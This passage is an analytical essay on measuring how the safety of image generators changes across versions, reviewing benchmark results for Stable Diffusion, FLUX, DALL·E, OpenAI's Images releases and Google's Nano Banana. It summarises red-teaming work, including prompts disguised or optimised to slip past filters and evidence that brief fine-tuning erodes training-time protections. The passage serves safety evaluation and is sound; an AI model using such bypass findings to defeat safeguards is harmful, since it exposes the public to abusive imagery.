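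The safety checker may also recognise nudity less reliably in XL's pictures than in those of 1.5, which would make XL look safer than it is. Another experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests how large this effect might be. They used pictures from version 1.5 to train detectors to tell machine-made pictures from real ones. A detector based on CLIP vectors, which the safety checker also uses, caught 96.0% of the pictures from 1.5 but 81.7% of those from XL. If the safety checker's sensitivity had dropped in the same proportion, and false alarms are ignored, an unchanged unsafe rate would have appeared to fall from 20.9% to 17.8%, whereas the measured rate fell to 11.3%.

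A second detector, which did not use CLIP, dropped from 98.4% to 36.7%, so a classifier can lose far more than that. But the safety checker works differently from the second detector, and visual inspection also showed the decline. The multi-headed classifier recorded a smaller decline. The fall in sexual content from 1.5 to XL is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

The periods hardly overlap either, since Wu's three versions span nine months out of more than three years. Stable Diffusion's unsafe rate fell by nearly ten points in those months, whereas it would have risen by four or five if it had followed the trend of the 17 models. But version 1.5 was an unusual starting point, because its developers had not filtered pornography out of the training data. Introducing any reasonable filter would have improved on that, but later versions could not repeat that gain.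 Stability AI's later models may have stayed level, as Stable Cascade did, or become less safe again. Neither paper gives figures for Stable Diffusion 3 or 3.5 that would settle this.

Both findings can therefore be true. Stable Diffusion produced less nudity with each of two early updates, while open-weight models in general became more likely, over a longer period, to produce pictures that LlavaGuard considers unsafe. Wu and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other models, whose developers may have had different priorities. Their study also does not show that updates make models safer in general, because they found no improvement in the non-sexual categories they inspected.

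### Seventeen models from fewer families

Friedrich and colleagues give a p-value of 0.015 for the trend. This is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as 0.58, in either direction, if release date and safety had nothing to do with each other. One can reproduce the figure with the usual approximation for $n$ models and a rank correlation $r$,

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}} = 0.58\sqrt{\frac{15}{1-0.58^2}} \approx 2.76,$$

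which, with 15 degrees of freedom, gives $p \approx 0.015$. The calculation treats the 17 models as 17 independent observations.

Models from the same family share training data, weights or a developer's policy, so if one has a high unsafe rate, the others are likely to have one too. For example, Stable Diffusion 2.1 is 2.0 with some more training, and the two open versions of FLUX.1 are both distilled copies. Adding a second model from the same family to a graph therefore provides less new information than adding an unrelated model would.

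The formula from the previous section for several pictures from one prompt gives a rough idea of the loss. Suppose the 17 models came from six families, about 2.8 models per family, and the correlation between unsafe rates within a family were 0.5. The variance would then be $1 + 1.8 \times 0.5 = 1.9$ times as large, and the 17 models would be worth about nine independent ones. With nine independent models, a correlation of 0.58 has a p-value of about 0.10, which most researchers would not consider firm evidence of a trend. The number of families and the within-family correlation are invented, so the true p-value could be higher or lower than 0.10, but it is probably higher than 0.015.

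The uncertainty comes from the small number of developers and from how they happen to differ. Generating more pictures would not help, because with 10,000 pictures the standard error of a single model's unsafe rate is already about 0.4 percentage points.

### A rising trend made of improving families

Even if the trend is real, it doesn't follow that any developer's models became less safe. Suppose three developers each publish two versions, a year apart. The first developer's unsafe rate falls from 24% in 2022 to 18% in 2023, the second's from 32% in 2023 to 26% in 2024, and the third's from 40% in 2025 to 34% in 2026. Every update lowers the rate by six percentage points, but a straight line fitted to all six models rises by 3.6 points a year because the developers who arrived later started from higher rates.

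Statisticians know this as Simpson's paradox. The slope of the line through all the models is a weighted average of two other slopes,

$$\beta = w\,\beta_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,\beta_{\text{between}}.$$

Here $\beta_{\text{within}}$ is the average change per year within a family, $\beta_{\text{between}}$ is the slope of a line through the family averages, and $w$ is the share of the variation in release dates that occurs within families. In the example, $\beta_{\text{within}}$ is −6 and $\beta_{\text{between}}$ is about 5.1, but $w$ is only 0.14, so the overall slope almost entirely reflects which developers were active when.

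Something similar could easily happen with real open-weight models. The three versions that Wu and colleagues tested date from 2022 and 2023, while FLUX.1 appeared in August 2024 and Qwen-Image in August 2025. In a collection of models from these years, the older ones will tend to come from Stability AI and the later ones from newer companies. If the newer companies filter their data less strictly, or filter it for other things, the unsafe rate will rise over time even if each company improves its own models. The rate could equally be rising because each family became less safe, and we can only distinguish these explanations by looking at the rates of individual models.

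This matters to someone deciding whether to replace a model they already use with its successor, but not much to someone who wants to know what kind of pictures the latest open models will produce, whoever made them. The trend doesn't tell the first person whether the successor will be more or less safe.

### What the rise may reflect

Friedrich and colleagues write that rising unsafe rates need not mean weaker protection, since newer models follow prompts better and produce more realistic pictures, and either could raise the measured rate. They suggest that nudity did not rise with the other categories because most major providers filter sexual pictures out of the training data but pay less attention to other kinds of harm.

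Developers also disagree on what to prevent. A company that concentrates on illegal material, such as sexual pictures of children or intimate pictures of real people made without their consent, could prevent it well and still score badly on a test that also covers weapons and disasters. Black Forest Labs, the maker of FLUX, seems to have these priorities. Black Forest Labs (2026) describes removing known child abuse material from the training data with the help of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit, and then fine-tuning the models to suppress concepts that users could combine into such pictures or into non-consensual intimate ones. These measures would probably do little to lower a model's unsafe rate for hate or self-harm. The researchers could not legally test for child abuse material, so their unsafe rate does not measure how well a model prevents it.

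Black Forest Labs' licences for its most capable open models require users to run filters. This protects the public only if users comply, so Friedrich and colleagues consider changes made during training a more durable protection for open-weight models. Comparing models without filters tests those changes, but it will make a model whose developer relies mainly on filters look worse than it is when people use it as intended.

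The paper's first author, Felix Friedrich, works at both Black Forest Labs and the Technical University of Darmstadt, and the company provided some of the computing power. Black Forest Labs also competes with the developers of other open-weight models. The main result is unflattering to the company, whose models are all recent, but the remark about providers who concentrate on illegal content, though sensible in itself, fits its published policy well. The paper also names Black Forest Labs and OpenAI as examples when it calls for more openness about safety measures. The affiliation is a further reason to publish the rates for individual models, so that outsiders can see how the FLUX models compare.

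LlavaGuard has a similar connection to the authors, four of whom (out of five) also worked on the paper by Helff and colleagues that introduced it. This is a further reason to use a second judge for the 17 models, though it doesn't make LlavaGuard inaccurate. The Stable Diffusion safety checker would be an especially informative choice. If it showed no rise on the same pictures, that would confirm that the trend comes mainly from kinds of harm that Wu and colleagues could not measure.

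The individual rates could also be used to test directly whether updates make models less safe. The test would compare each model only with its predecessor in the same family, separately for each kind of harm. If the 17 models came from eight families, there would be nine comparisons for each kind of harm. If updates were as likely to lower the unsafe rate as to raise it, at least eight of the nine would go in the same direction only about 4% of the time. Distilled copies and other variants that a developer publishes alongside a model are not updates, so the test would have to leave them out.

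## Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned and distilled versions

A fine-tuned or distilled copy may share its parent's weaknesses because it starts from a finished model. Further training can also repair a weakness, or undo a protection that the parent's developer gained by filtering the training data. Finding out which happened requires the same measurement for the parent and the copy, but many benchmarks test only one of them.

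### Two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5

MMDT, the benchmark in which Xu and colleagues tested generators on disturbed prompts, includes two models fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5, one towards photographs and the other towards Midjourney's style. The first, dreamlike.art's *Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0*, was trained on 768-pixel pictures, according to its model card. PromptHero reports training the second, *Openjourney v4*, for 12,400 steps on more than 124,000 pictures made with Midjourney.

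The table gives their robust accuracy in per cent, with Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 2 for comparison.

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Spatial relations | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamlike | 75.38 | 62.98 | 26.71 | 48.70 |
| Openjourney | 75.28 | 58.59 | 24.18 | 46.22 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 74.20 | 68.39 | 35.20 | 54.00 |
| DALL·E 2 | 76.95 | 55.72 | 26.00 | 46.66 |

The siblings differ by less than one prompt out of 681 on objects. The gaps on attributes (4.4 points) and spatial relations (2.5 points) are both less than twice their standard error. XL scores about the same as the siblings on objects but 5 to 11 points higher on the other two tasks.

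Similar failure rates are poor evidence that two models are related. Openjourney and Dreamlike are related, but DALL·E 2, which shares no known component with either, has failure rates just as similar to theirs. Averaged over the three tasks, Openjourney is 2.3 points away from Dreamlike and 2.1 points away from DALL·E 2.

The comparison also lacks a score for the base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it can't show whether fine-tuning changed robustness. A base score of 75% of objects drawn correctly would mean no change, while 65% would mean that both derived models improved by ten points. Testing 1.5 on all 2,848 prompts would be biased against it, because the team developed about 533 of them on 1.5 and kept only those that made it fail. A fairer test would use the roughly 2,300 prompts developed on the other two surrogates.

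About 216 of the prompts developed on 1.5 test objects, and the parent failed on all of them. Each copy failed on about 168 object prompts in the whole benchmark. Even if all 168 were among those 216, the copy drew the other 48 correctly, so at least 22% of the parent's failures on objects did not carry over. If the copies' failures were spread evenly over the three surrogates, about 75% of the parent's failures would not have carried over. With new starting noise, the parent would probably have drawn some of these prompts correctly too.

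The benchmark does score the parent on one other test, which measures how well a generator remembers its training pictures. Xu and colleagues gave each open model 994 captions from LAION's data, generated three pictures per caption, and recorded the highest CLIP similarity to the original picture. The average was 0.741 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.739 for Openjourney and 0.730 for Dreamlike. Openjourney scored almost the same as its parent, while Dreamlike was about as far below the parent as XL (0.752) was above it. The test doesn't measure robustness, but Dreamlike's lower score is a reason not to use one fine-tuned model's results in place of its parent's.

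The siblings again had similar results on harmful requests. Dreamlike produced a harmful picture for 28.1% of 360 plainly worded requests and Openjourney for 24.4%, a difference of about one standard error. A filter may explain part of this difference, because 6.4% of the requests did not reach Openjourney, while all of them reached Dreamlike. XL, which handled disturbed prompts best, had the highest rate of the three at 32.2%.

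A copy can also acquire a problem that barely shows up in such an average. dreamlike.art warns that its model tends to produce nudity and advises users who don't want it to exclude it with the negative prompt. Only six of MMDT's 36 categories of harm cover nudity and adult sexual content. If the rate in those six doubled from 30% to 60%, the overall rate would rise by five percentage points.

### Fine-tuning on safe pictures

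Friedrich and colleagues measured seven image generators before and after fine-tuning. They had trained the generators, all of the same design, on data sets that differed in size and in their share of unsafe pictures. They then fine-tuned each one on Alchemist, a collection of real pictures selected for their beauty. About 3,100 of its 3,350 pictures were still online, and all four of the team's judges rated the collection entirely safe. Fine-tuning each model took 20,000 steps and used every picture roughly 1,600 times.

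The table gives the share of pictures that LlavaGuard flagged.

| Original training data | Unsafe share of that data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million pictures | 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | 8.7 |
| 8 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| 8 million | 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | 4.4 |
| 8 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 5.8 |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% | 29.3% | 7.8 |
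| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 30.2% | 4.0 |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 33.1% | 9.6 |

Every model became less safe after fine-tuning. The cleanest one became about as unsafe as the model trained on 5% unsafe pictures had been before fine-tuning. Among the models trained on 8 million pictures, the gap between the cleanest and the most contaminated shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

The rise is well established, since even the smallest, 4.0 points, is about six times its sampling error. It is less certain that clean models lose the most. The team fine-tuned each model only once, and the largest rise occurred in the model trained on 100,000 pictures, whose data was not clean. The team's experiment with different seeds also showed that rates for the 0% condition varied a good deal between training runs, so some of the difference between 8.7 and 6.0 points could be chance.

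The new pictures were safe, so the models are very unlikely to have learnt from them what a wound looks like. Friedrich and colleagues consider it plausible that training on beautiful pictures made the models more capable and realistic, and that this raises the measured unsafe rate whatever the training pictures show. They did not test this. One test would be to fine-tune the same model on equally safe but plainer pictures. If the explanation is right, the unsafe rate should rise less.

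Another possible explanation is that the seven models had learnt from synthetic pictures, made by other generators, whereas Alchemist's are real. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model from scratch on about 1.5 million real pictures that LlavaGuard had rated safe, and 23.1% of its output was unsafe. That is about three-quarters of the way from 16.6% to 25.3%, without any fine-tuning for beauty. Real photographs may raise the rate by teaching realism, in which case both explanations are partly right. Fine-tuning on beautiful, safe, synthetic pictures would help to tell them apart.

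LlavaGuard could also have contributed to the measured rise, because the team reports only its classifications for the fine-tuned models, and artifacts from too much training can trigger it. But fine-tuning the cleanest model for only 1,000 steps raised the rate from 15.8% to 24.5% on a sample of 4,000 prompts. That matches the original rise of 8.7 points, so the long training and its artifacts were not necessary for the effect. A hobbyist's brief fine-tuning could be enough to cause it.

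### How much protection survives

Whether a protection has survived depends on what one compares the copy with. The obvious comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning. But an unprotected model becomes less safe too, so the protected one may still be the better starting point. Let $P$ be the unsafe rate of the protected model and $U$ that of a less protected one, and let $P'$ and $U'$ be their rates after identical fine-tuning. The share of the advantage that survives is

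$$K = \frac{U' - P'}{U - P}.$$

$K$ is 1 if the protected model has kept its whole lead and 0 if the two models have become equally unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues do not calculate $K$, but it follows from their rates.

| Protected model | Less protected model | Lead before (points) | Lead after (points) | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% unsafe data, 8 million | 1.2%, 8 million | 4.0 | 1.3 | 33% |
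| 0%, 8 million | 9.6%, 8 million | 9.8 | 6.9 | 70% |
| 1.2%, 8 million | 9.6%, 8 million | 5.8 | 5.6 | 97% |
| 1.2%, 1 million | 9.6%, 1 million | 4.7 | 0.9 | 19% |
| SafeCLIP encoder, 0% | T5-Gemma encoder, 0% | 6.6 | 5.9 | 90% |

The first row is the most relevant to a developer, because 1.2% was the unsafe share of the team's collection before filtering. Fine-tuning erased two thirds of the advantage gained by removing the unsafe pictures.

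The third and fourth rows compare the same two shares of unsafe data, but the results are very different, at 97% and 19%. Sampling error is too small to explain this. The cause may be the size of the data set, or that the larger set reached 9.6% by repeating unsafe pictures while the smaller one did not. It could also be variation between training runs, because each figure compares two models, each trained only once. The first row has the same limitation, so "two thirds" may not hold in general.

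The last row concerns SafeCLIP, a version of the CLIP text encoder that its developers retrained to remove unsafe concepts. Friedrich and colleagues built one generator with SafeCLIP and another with T5-Gemma, an ordinary encoder. They trained both on the data without detected unsafe pictures, then fine-tuned both for 1,000 steps on Alchemist. The SafeCLIP model's unsafe rate doubled from 9.2% to 18.6%, which is higher than the T5-Gemma model's rate before fine-tuning (15.8%). But the T5-Gemma model's rate also rose, to 24.5%, so the gap between the two models only narrowed from 6.6 to 5.9 percentage points.

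A likely reason is that the generator keeps its text encoder frozen, so fine-tuning changes the backbone but not SafeCLIP. However, some of the lead may not come from safety training. Before fine-tuning, a third generator with the plain CLIP encoder had an unsafe rate of 14.7%, compared with 16.6% with T5-Gemma on the same full set of prompts. The fine-tuning comparison did not include the plain CLIP generator, so it can't show how much of the surviving lead comes from SafeCLIP's retraining.

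Protection in the backbone, such as Black Forest Labs' suppression of certain concepts, may be more fragile, because further training changes the weights that hold it. The SafeCLIP result doesn't show how well such protection lasts. Measuring this would require fine-tuning versions of the model with and without the suppression on the same harmless pictures and comparing their rates.

### Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its distilled copy

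In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its distilled four-step version, Large Turbo, on 1,184 harmful prompts. Most came from collections that Wu and colleagues had also used. The team added 30 versions of the template prompts, rewritten as longer, more detailed full sentences. They switched off all safeguards, generated ten pictures per prompt and classified the pictures automatically with OpenAI's Moderation API.

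On the long template prompts, 28.0% of the teacher's pictures were unsafe, compared with 20.0% of the student's. This difference comes from only 30 prompts, and it is just a little larger than its standard error if pictures from the same prompt are as strongly correlated as in Friedrich and colleagues' repeated-seed test.

The team published two further sets of results for all the prompts. For the first, it ran the pictures through an image filter and counted those that got through but were then judged unsafe by the Moderation API. For the second, it ran the multi-headed safety classifier on the unfiltered pictures. The table shows the unsafe rates in per cent. The last row is the average across collections, weighted by the number of prompts in each.

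| Prompts | Number | Large, filter and Moderation API | Turbo, filter and Moderation API | Large, multi-headed classifier | Turbo, multi-headed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 220 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 10.7 | 4.7 |
| Lexica | 404 | 7.3 | 3.4 | 18.7 | 21.6 |
| 4chan | 500 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 7.6 |
| Short templates | 30 | 27.7 | 20.3 | 41.0 | 43.0 |
| Long templates | 30 | 19.0 | 15.0 | 38.3 | 33.7 |
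| All | 1,184 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 10.9 | 13.4 |

The student is safer than its teacher on all five collections by the first measure, but less safe on three of them and overall by the second. The two measures disagree most on the 4chan prompts, where the student's rate is about half the teacher's by the first and six times as high by the second. The Moderation API is probably more accurate, since it agreed with human annotators on 89.2% of 400 pictures, compared with 73.5% for the multi-headed classifier and 59.0% for the Stable Diffusion safety checker. But the first measure also depends on the filter, which may catch more of one model's unsafe pictures than of the other's. Unfiltered rates from the Moderation API for each collection would be a better basis for ranking the two models.

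Both models often failed to produce a meaningful picture. Leng and colleagues took 50 of the 4chan prompts, wrote a harmless version of each, and counted damaged pictures, such as those with random pixels or garbled lettering. The teacher's pictures were damaged for 80.0% of the harmful prompts and 75.5% of the harmless ones, and the student's for 66.0% and 66.5%. The similar rates suggest that the complicated wording caused the damage, rather than the harmful subject.

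The Moderation API labelled nearly all the damaged pictures from harmful prompts as safe. The student produces fewer damaged pictures than the teacher, leaving more that could be unsafe, so one would expect it to have a higher unsafe rate. The multi-headed classifier's results on the 4chan prompts fit that expectation, but the filtered results do not. If the filtered results are right, the student's intact pictures must be considerably less likely to be unsafe than the teacher's.

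The student fully kept one of its teacher's weaknesses. Neither model could follow the 30 long template prompts when the team translated them into Chinese, so neither produced any unsafe pictures. Their pictures were damaged or unrelated to the request.

It is unclear whether distillation itself reduced the damage, because Turbo also takes far fewer steps than Large. Comparing other teacher–student pairs might help answer this, but some teachers are only available as hosted services. Leng and colleagues also tested FLUX.1 schnell, which had an unsafe rate of 35.0% on the long template prompts according to the multi-headed classifier, close to Turbo's 33.7%. But its teacher, FLUX.1 pro, is one of these hosted models, so comparing the two would measure the service's safeguards as well as the effects of distillation.

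## Comparing successive versions of hosted products

A tester who sends a prompt to a hosted generator, such as OpenAI's or Google's, gets back a picture, a refusal or an error message. That result depends on both the model and its safeguards. If a new version returns fewer harmful pictures than the old one, the image model may have improved, or the company may have added a stricter filter to a model that still produces as many harmful pictures as before.

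### Separating the model from its safeguards

The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI's account of the product's risks and safety tests, lists five safeguards around the image model. ChatGPT may refuse the request, classifiers and blocklists check the wording, ChatGPT rewrites the prompt to remove details such as the names of public figures, and image classifiers check the result.

Suppose that a share $p$ of harmful requests reaches the image model, that a share $g$ of the resulting pictures is unsafe, and that the image filter catches a share $s$ of those. The share of requests for which the user receives an unsafe picture is then

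$$h = p\,g\,(1-s).$$

Only $g$ describes the image model, and even $g$ depends on how the service rewrites prompts. An outsider can measure $h$ but can't calculate $g$ from it without knowing $p$ and $s$. Recording each outcome separately at least narrows the possibilities.

| What comes back | Likely cause | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal in words | Chat model | The full text |
| An error message | Prompt filter or image filter | The message and how long it took to arrive |
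| A black picture | Image filter | A block, not a safe picture |
| A picture that leaves out part of the request | Prompt rewriting, or the image model itself | The rewritten prompt, if the service returns it |

Some safeguards are invisible to the user. When a classifier detected a sexually suggestive picture from DALL·E 3, the service reran the prompt in a mode that steers generation away from the flagged content. The user received an ordinary picture, so a tester would have attributed the safe result to the image model.

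Safeguards can also change while the image model stays the same. An early version of that classifier caught one of 64 difficult test pictures. After OpenAI improved its training and made it examine three sections of each picture, it caught 50. Such an update between two tests would make a product look much safer. Testers should therefore date every run and, if possible, test both versions within a few days of each other. They should also record how they accessed the product, because OpenAI warns that the safeguards in ChatGPT sometimes differ from those in the API, the interface for software developers.

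Some services let customers hold the model fixed. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* lists a snapshot dated September 8, 2026, whose behaviour should stay consistent. This applies to the model, so the filters around it may still change. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* advises customers who switch versions to record the old model, its settings and its results, and to keep the prompt, picture size and file format unchanged for the first comparison. The advice concerns picture quality but also suits safety tests.

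### Harmful requests to DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3

MMDT found that DALL·E 3 drew perturbed harmless prompts more accurately than DALL·E 2. It also contains 1,080 harmful requests. Xu and colleagues wrote 360 of them in plain words, ten for each of 36 kinds of harm. Another 360 are disguised, for instance as part of a fictional scene, and the last 360 are optimised to get past a filter. The team reports how many requests got past each product's safeguards and how many produced a picture that OpenAI's GPT-4o judged harmful.

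Xu and colleagues' harmful rate is a share of all prompts, according to the formula in their appendix, although their main text calls it a share of "generated responses", which suggests a rate per picture. The published numbers fit the formula. Amazon's Nova Canvas let through 57 of the 360 plain requests and has a harmful rate of 0.092, which corresponds to 33 pictures out of 360. No whole number out of 57 gives 0.092. Dividing the harmful rate by the share of requests let through therefore gives the share of returned pictures that were harmful.

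The table shows all three figures in per cent.

| Requests | DALL·E 2 bypass | DALL·E 2 harmful, per request | DALL·E 2 harmful, per picture | DALL·E 3 bypass | DALL·E 3 harmful, per request | DALL·E 3 harmful, per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61.7 | 12.8 | 20.7 | 50.3 | 12.2 | 24.3 |
| Disguised | 88.1 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 94.7 | 10.6 | 11.1 |
| Optimised | 85.6 | 24.4 | 28.6 | 73.3 | 18.6 | 25.4 |
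| All | 78.4 | 14.7 | 18.8 | 72.8 | 13.8 | 19.0 |

Overall, DALL·E 3 looks slightly safer than DALL·E 2, with ten fewer harmful pictures in 1,080 requests. It produced 21 fewer from the optimised set and two fewer from plain requests, but 13 more from disguised ones. If disguised requests had made up 47% of the test instead of a third, the two products would have tied, and with a larger share DALL·E 2 would have looked safer.

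Each of the two larger differences is slightly less than twice its standard error, so neither is strong evidence by itself. The contrast between them is about two and a half times its standard error, which is fair evidence that the ranking depends on the type of request.

DALL·E 3's small overall advantage comes from its safeguards. About 19% of the pictures each product returned were harmful, but DALL·E 3 returned fewer pictures. This fits OpenAI's disclosure that, for DALL·E 3, it replaced the broad filters that had removed sexual and violent pictures from DALL·E 2's training data with narrower ones aimed at the worst material.

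Even the rate per picture doesn't measure the image model alone. Xu and colleagues count a black picture as a filtered request, so an image filter may have removed the worst pictures before anyone judged them. The requests that a filter lets through are also milder than those it stops, and the optimised set gives a rough estimate of the difference. The team optimised only the plain requests that DALL·E 2 had refused, and left the other 60% or so unchanged. If the unchanged requests had the same results as before, about 42 of the 86 altered requests that got through produced harmful pictures, which is almost half, compared with 21% of the plain requests that DALL·E 2 had accepted.

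A stricter filter should lower the harmful share of the pictures that get through, even if the model stays the same. DALL·E 3's safeguards stopped more plain requests than DALL·E 2's did, but the harmful share of DALL·E 3's pictures was no lower. This gives no reason to think that the newer image model itself was safer.

The optimised set also favours DALL·E 3, because its prompts were optimised against DALL·E 2's filter rather than for DALL·E 3. Without that set, DALL·E 3 has the higher harmful rate, 11.4% compared with 9.9% for DALL·E 2, although the difference is smaller than its standard error.

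The 36 categories include alcohol, gambling, logos and flags, which many people would not call harmful and a company may allow on purpose. The rates therefore measure how often the products break the benchmark's rules, which may differ from OpenAI's.

### OpenAI's system cards since DALL·E 3

Developers can switch off their own safeguards, so they could publish the figures that outsiders lack. OpenAI has published some, but often without a matching figure for the previous version.

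In March 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o image generation, which, unlike DALL·E 3, builds images token by token inside a chat model. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives results with and without the chat model's refusals, with the prompt and image filters on in both cases. On prompts from human testers, the refusals reduced unsafe output from 4.5% to 2.9%, but they also raised the share of permitted requests that the product turned down from 5.9% to 14.4%. On prompts meant to reflect real use, they reduced unsafe output only from 7.1% to 6.8%.

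These figures describe GPT-4o alone. The addendum compares it with DALL·E 3 on demographic bias. For example, the 20 pictures generated from each prompt for an unspecified person included both men and women for 46% of GPT-4o's prompts and 35% of DALL·E 3's. This comparison doesn't measure resistance to harmful requests.

OpenAI also changed its rules between versions. It had tried to stop the DALL·E models from depicting any public figure, but it allowed GPT-4o to depict adult public figures who had not opted out. GPT-4o will therefore seem less safe than DALL·E 3 if every picture of a politician counts as a failure, but may not if each product is judged by its own rules. Researchers comparing versions should use one fixed set of rules and say whose rules they are.

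OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 evaluates the generator separately from the safeguards. The company generated pictures from 3,112 prompts designed to break its rules, had an automated grader judge each picture ten times, and checked which of the violating pictures its filters would have stopped. It tested both the standard "instant" mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request before generating a picture. It ran some prompts more than once in thinking mode, where violations were rare.

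| | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating before filters | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those that the filters caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating pictures that remained | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Instant mode generates more than three times as many violating pictures as thinking mode and depends much more on its filters, but a tester with access only to the finished product would conclude that the two modes are equally safe. OpenAI attributes the difference to training the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones. The image model may therefore have received milder instructions in thinking mode, so even the 6.7% doesn't describe the image model by itself.

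The two kinds of filter overlap heavily. In instant mode, the image filter by itself would have caught 87.3% of the violating pictures and the prompt filter 77.2%, but only 8.8% were caught by the prompt filter and not the image filter. A bypass rate based on prompt refusals would therefore miss much of the protection. These figures don't show whether Images 2.0 was safer than its predecessor, Images 1.5, because they compare two modes of one version.

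OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) compares the new version with the previous one on the same prompts. Images 2.5 comes as two models, Sunburst and Flare. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the others if every blocked request would have produced an unsafe picture.

| Outcome (%) | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture | 75.2 | 77.0 | 79.4 |
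| Blocked | 23.1 | 21.9 | 19.2 |
| Unsafe picture shown | 1.64 | 1.09 | 1.41 |
| Unsafe before blocking | 24.7 | 23.0 | 20.6 |
| Share of those blocked | 93.4 | 95.3 | 93.2 |

In OpenAI's paired test, both new models produced safe pictures more often than Images 2.0, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. For both models, the decline in unsafe pictures shown could be due to chance. Some of the results by category are based on very few pictures. For instance, unsafe extremist pictures fell from 2.56% to zero, which, judging by the percentages, was probably a change of one picture out of 39.

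If the declines are real, Sunburst's comes mostly from better blocking, while Flare's comes entirely from generating fewer unsafe pictures. If Sunburst had blocked the same share of pictures as Images 2.0, it would have shown unsafe pictures 1.52% of the time instead of 1.09%.

The balance also varies by subject. Sunburst's safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts but only 11.9% of the hateful ones. Most of the hateful prompts led to pictures the grader considered safe. A weaker image filter would therefore matter far more for sexual content than for hate.

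Figures from different system cards can't be compared directly. OpenAI reported a rate of undetected violations of 0.9% for Images 2.0 in instant mode in April, and 1.64% for Images 2.0 in September. The prompts, the grading or the safeguards may have changed. Comparing the April figure with Sunburst's 1.09% would suggest that the new version was worse, but it did better than Images 2.0 on identical prompts.

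Such comparisons also become outdated quickly. OpenAI released version 2.6 on November 4, eight weeks after the card for 2.5, according to its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

### Pictures that help someone do harm

Independent researchers have also compared versions of hosted products on identical prompts. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 669 prompts for pictures that are dangerous because of how they could be used, such as forged records or posters with unsafe medical advice. They gave the prompts to 11 generators and recorded how often each refused. Three vision-language models from different companies then rated each picture from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the prompt and how fully it realised the harmful purpose. On 300 pictures, the models ranked the results much as human raters did, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.94.

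The table includes three product lines with more than one version. GPT Image 2 is the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0.

| Developer | Model | Refused (%) | Match with prompt | Harm realised | Harm rated above 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT Image 1.5 | 3.59 | 4.55 | 4.91 | 91.69 |
| OpenAI | GPT Image 2 | 5.38 | 4.64 | 4.93 | 94.62 |
| Google | Nano Banana | 2.69 | 4.01 | 3.93 | 24.81 |
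| Google | Nano Banana Pro | 2.54 | 4.62 | 4.84 | 85.56 |
| Google | Nano Banana 2 | 2.99 | 4.33 | 4.59 | 62.48 |
| ByteDance | Seedream 4.5 | 1.94 | 4.06 | 4.56 | 58.56 |
| ByteDance | Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.54 | 4.09 | 4.37 | 38.44 |

OpenAI's newer model refused 36 requests, compared with 24 for the older one, but the share of results with a harm rating above 4 did not fall. If the researchers had counted only refusals, the newer model would have looked safer.

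Zhu and colleagues describe that share as a percentage of the pictures they assessed, but six of their eleven percentages, including those for GPT Image 2, Nano Banana and Nano Banana 2, match a whole number only when calculated out of all 669 prompts, not out of the prompts that the product accepted. The percentages may therefore already be rates per request. If they are rates per picture, the rates per request are 88.4% for GPT Image 1.5 and 89.5% for GPT Image 2. Either way, the results don't suggest that the newer model is safer.

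The change between Google's versions is much larger. The share with a rating above 4 was 24.8% for Nano Banana and 62.5% for Nano Banana 2, while refusals stayed at about 3%. Whether the update is a deterioration depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Nano Banana Pro, released in 2025, had a share of 85.6%, so a customer who moved from Pro to the newer Nano Banana 2 would have received fewer highly rated harmful pictures. ByteDance's figures fell by 20 points from Seedream 4.5 to 5.0 Lite, but the drop may reflect the newer model being a "Lite" edition rather than a change in the product line as a whole.

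These results differ greatly from OpenAI's own figures for Images 2.0, which show about 1% to 2% unsafe output. The two tests used different prompts and rules, and existing filters may not recognise this kind of harm. Zhu and colleagues gave five safety classifiers 500 pictures that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful. Given only the picture, the best classifier flagged 44.0% of them. LlavaGuard, which was used to measure the rising trend among open-weight models, flagged 1.6%, so a comparison that relied on it would have missed almost all of the difference between Nano Banana and Nano Banana 2.

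## Tracing a difference to training data, text encoder or model size

Stable Diffusion 2.1 differs from 1.5 in its filtered data, text encoder and backbone, so the 6.5-point fall in the unsafe rate that Wu and colleagues measured is the combined effect of at least three changes, and outsiders can measure only the total. The data filtering may have caused the whole fall, or it may have lowered the rate by ten points while the new encoder raised it by 3.5. Generating more images or judging them more accurately would not distinguish these cases.

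Later training is another possible cause. Many developers finish a generator by tuning it on people's choices between pictures, which are in effect a second training set. In *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a model tuned on all of one such dataset could produce harmful pictures even for neutral prompts, while tuning on a filtered subset avoided this. The test used only three prompts, with 200 pictures each. Still, a developer who strictly filters the original training data could apparently reintroduce harmful output through later tuning.

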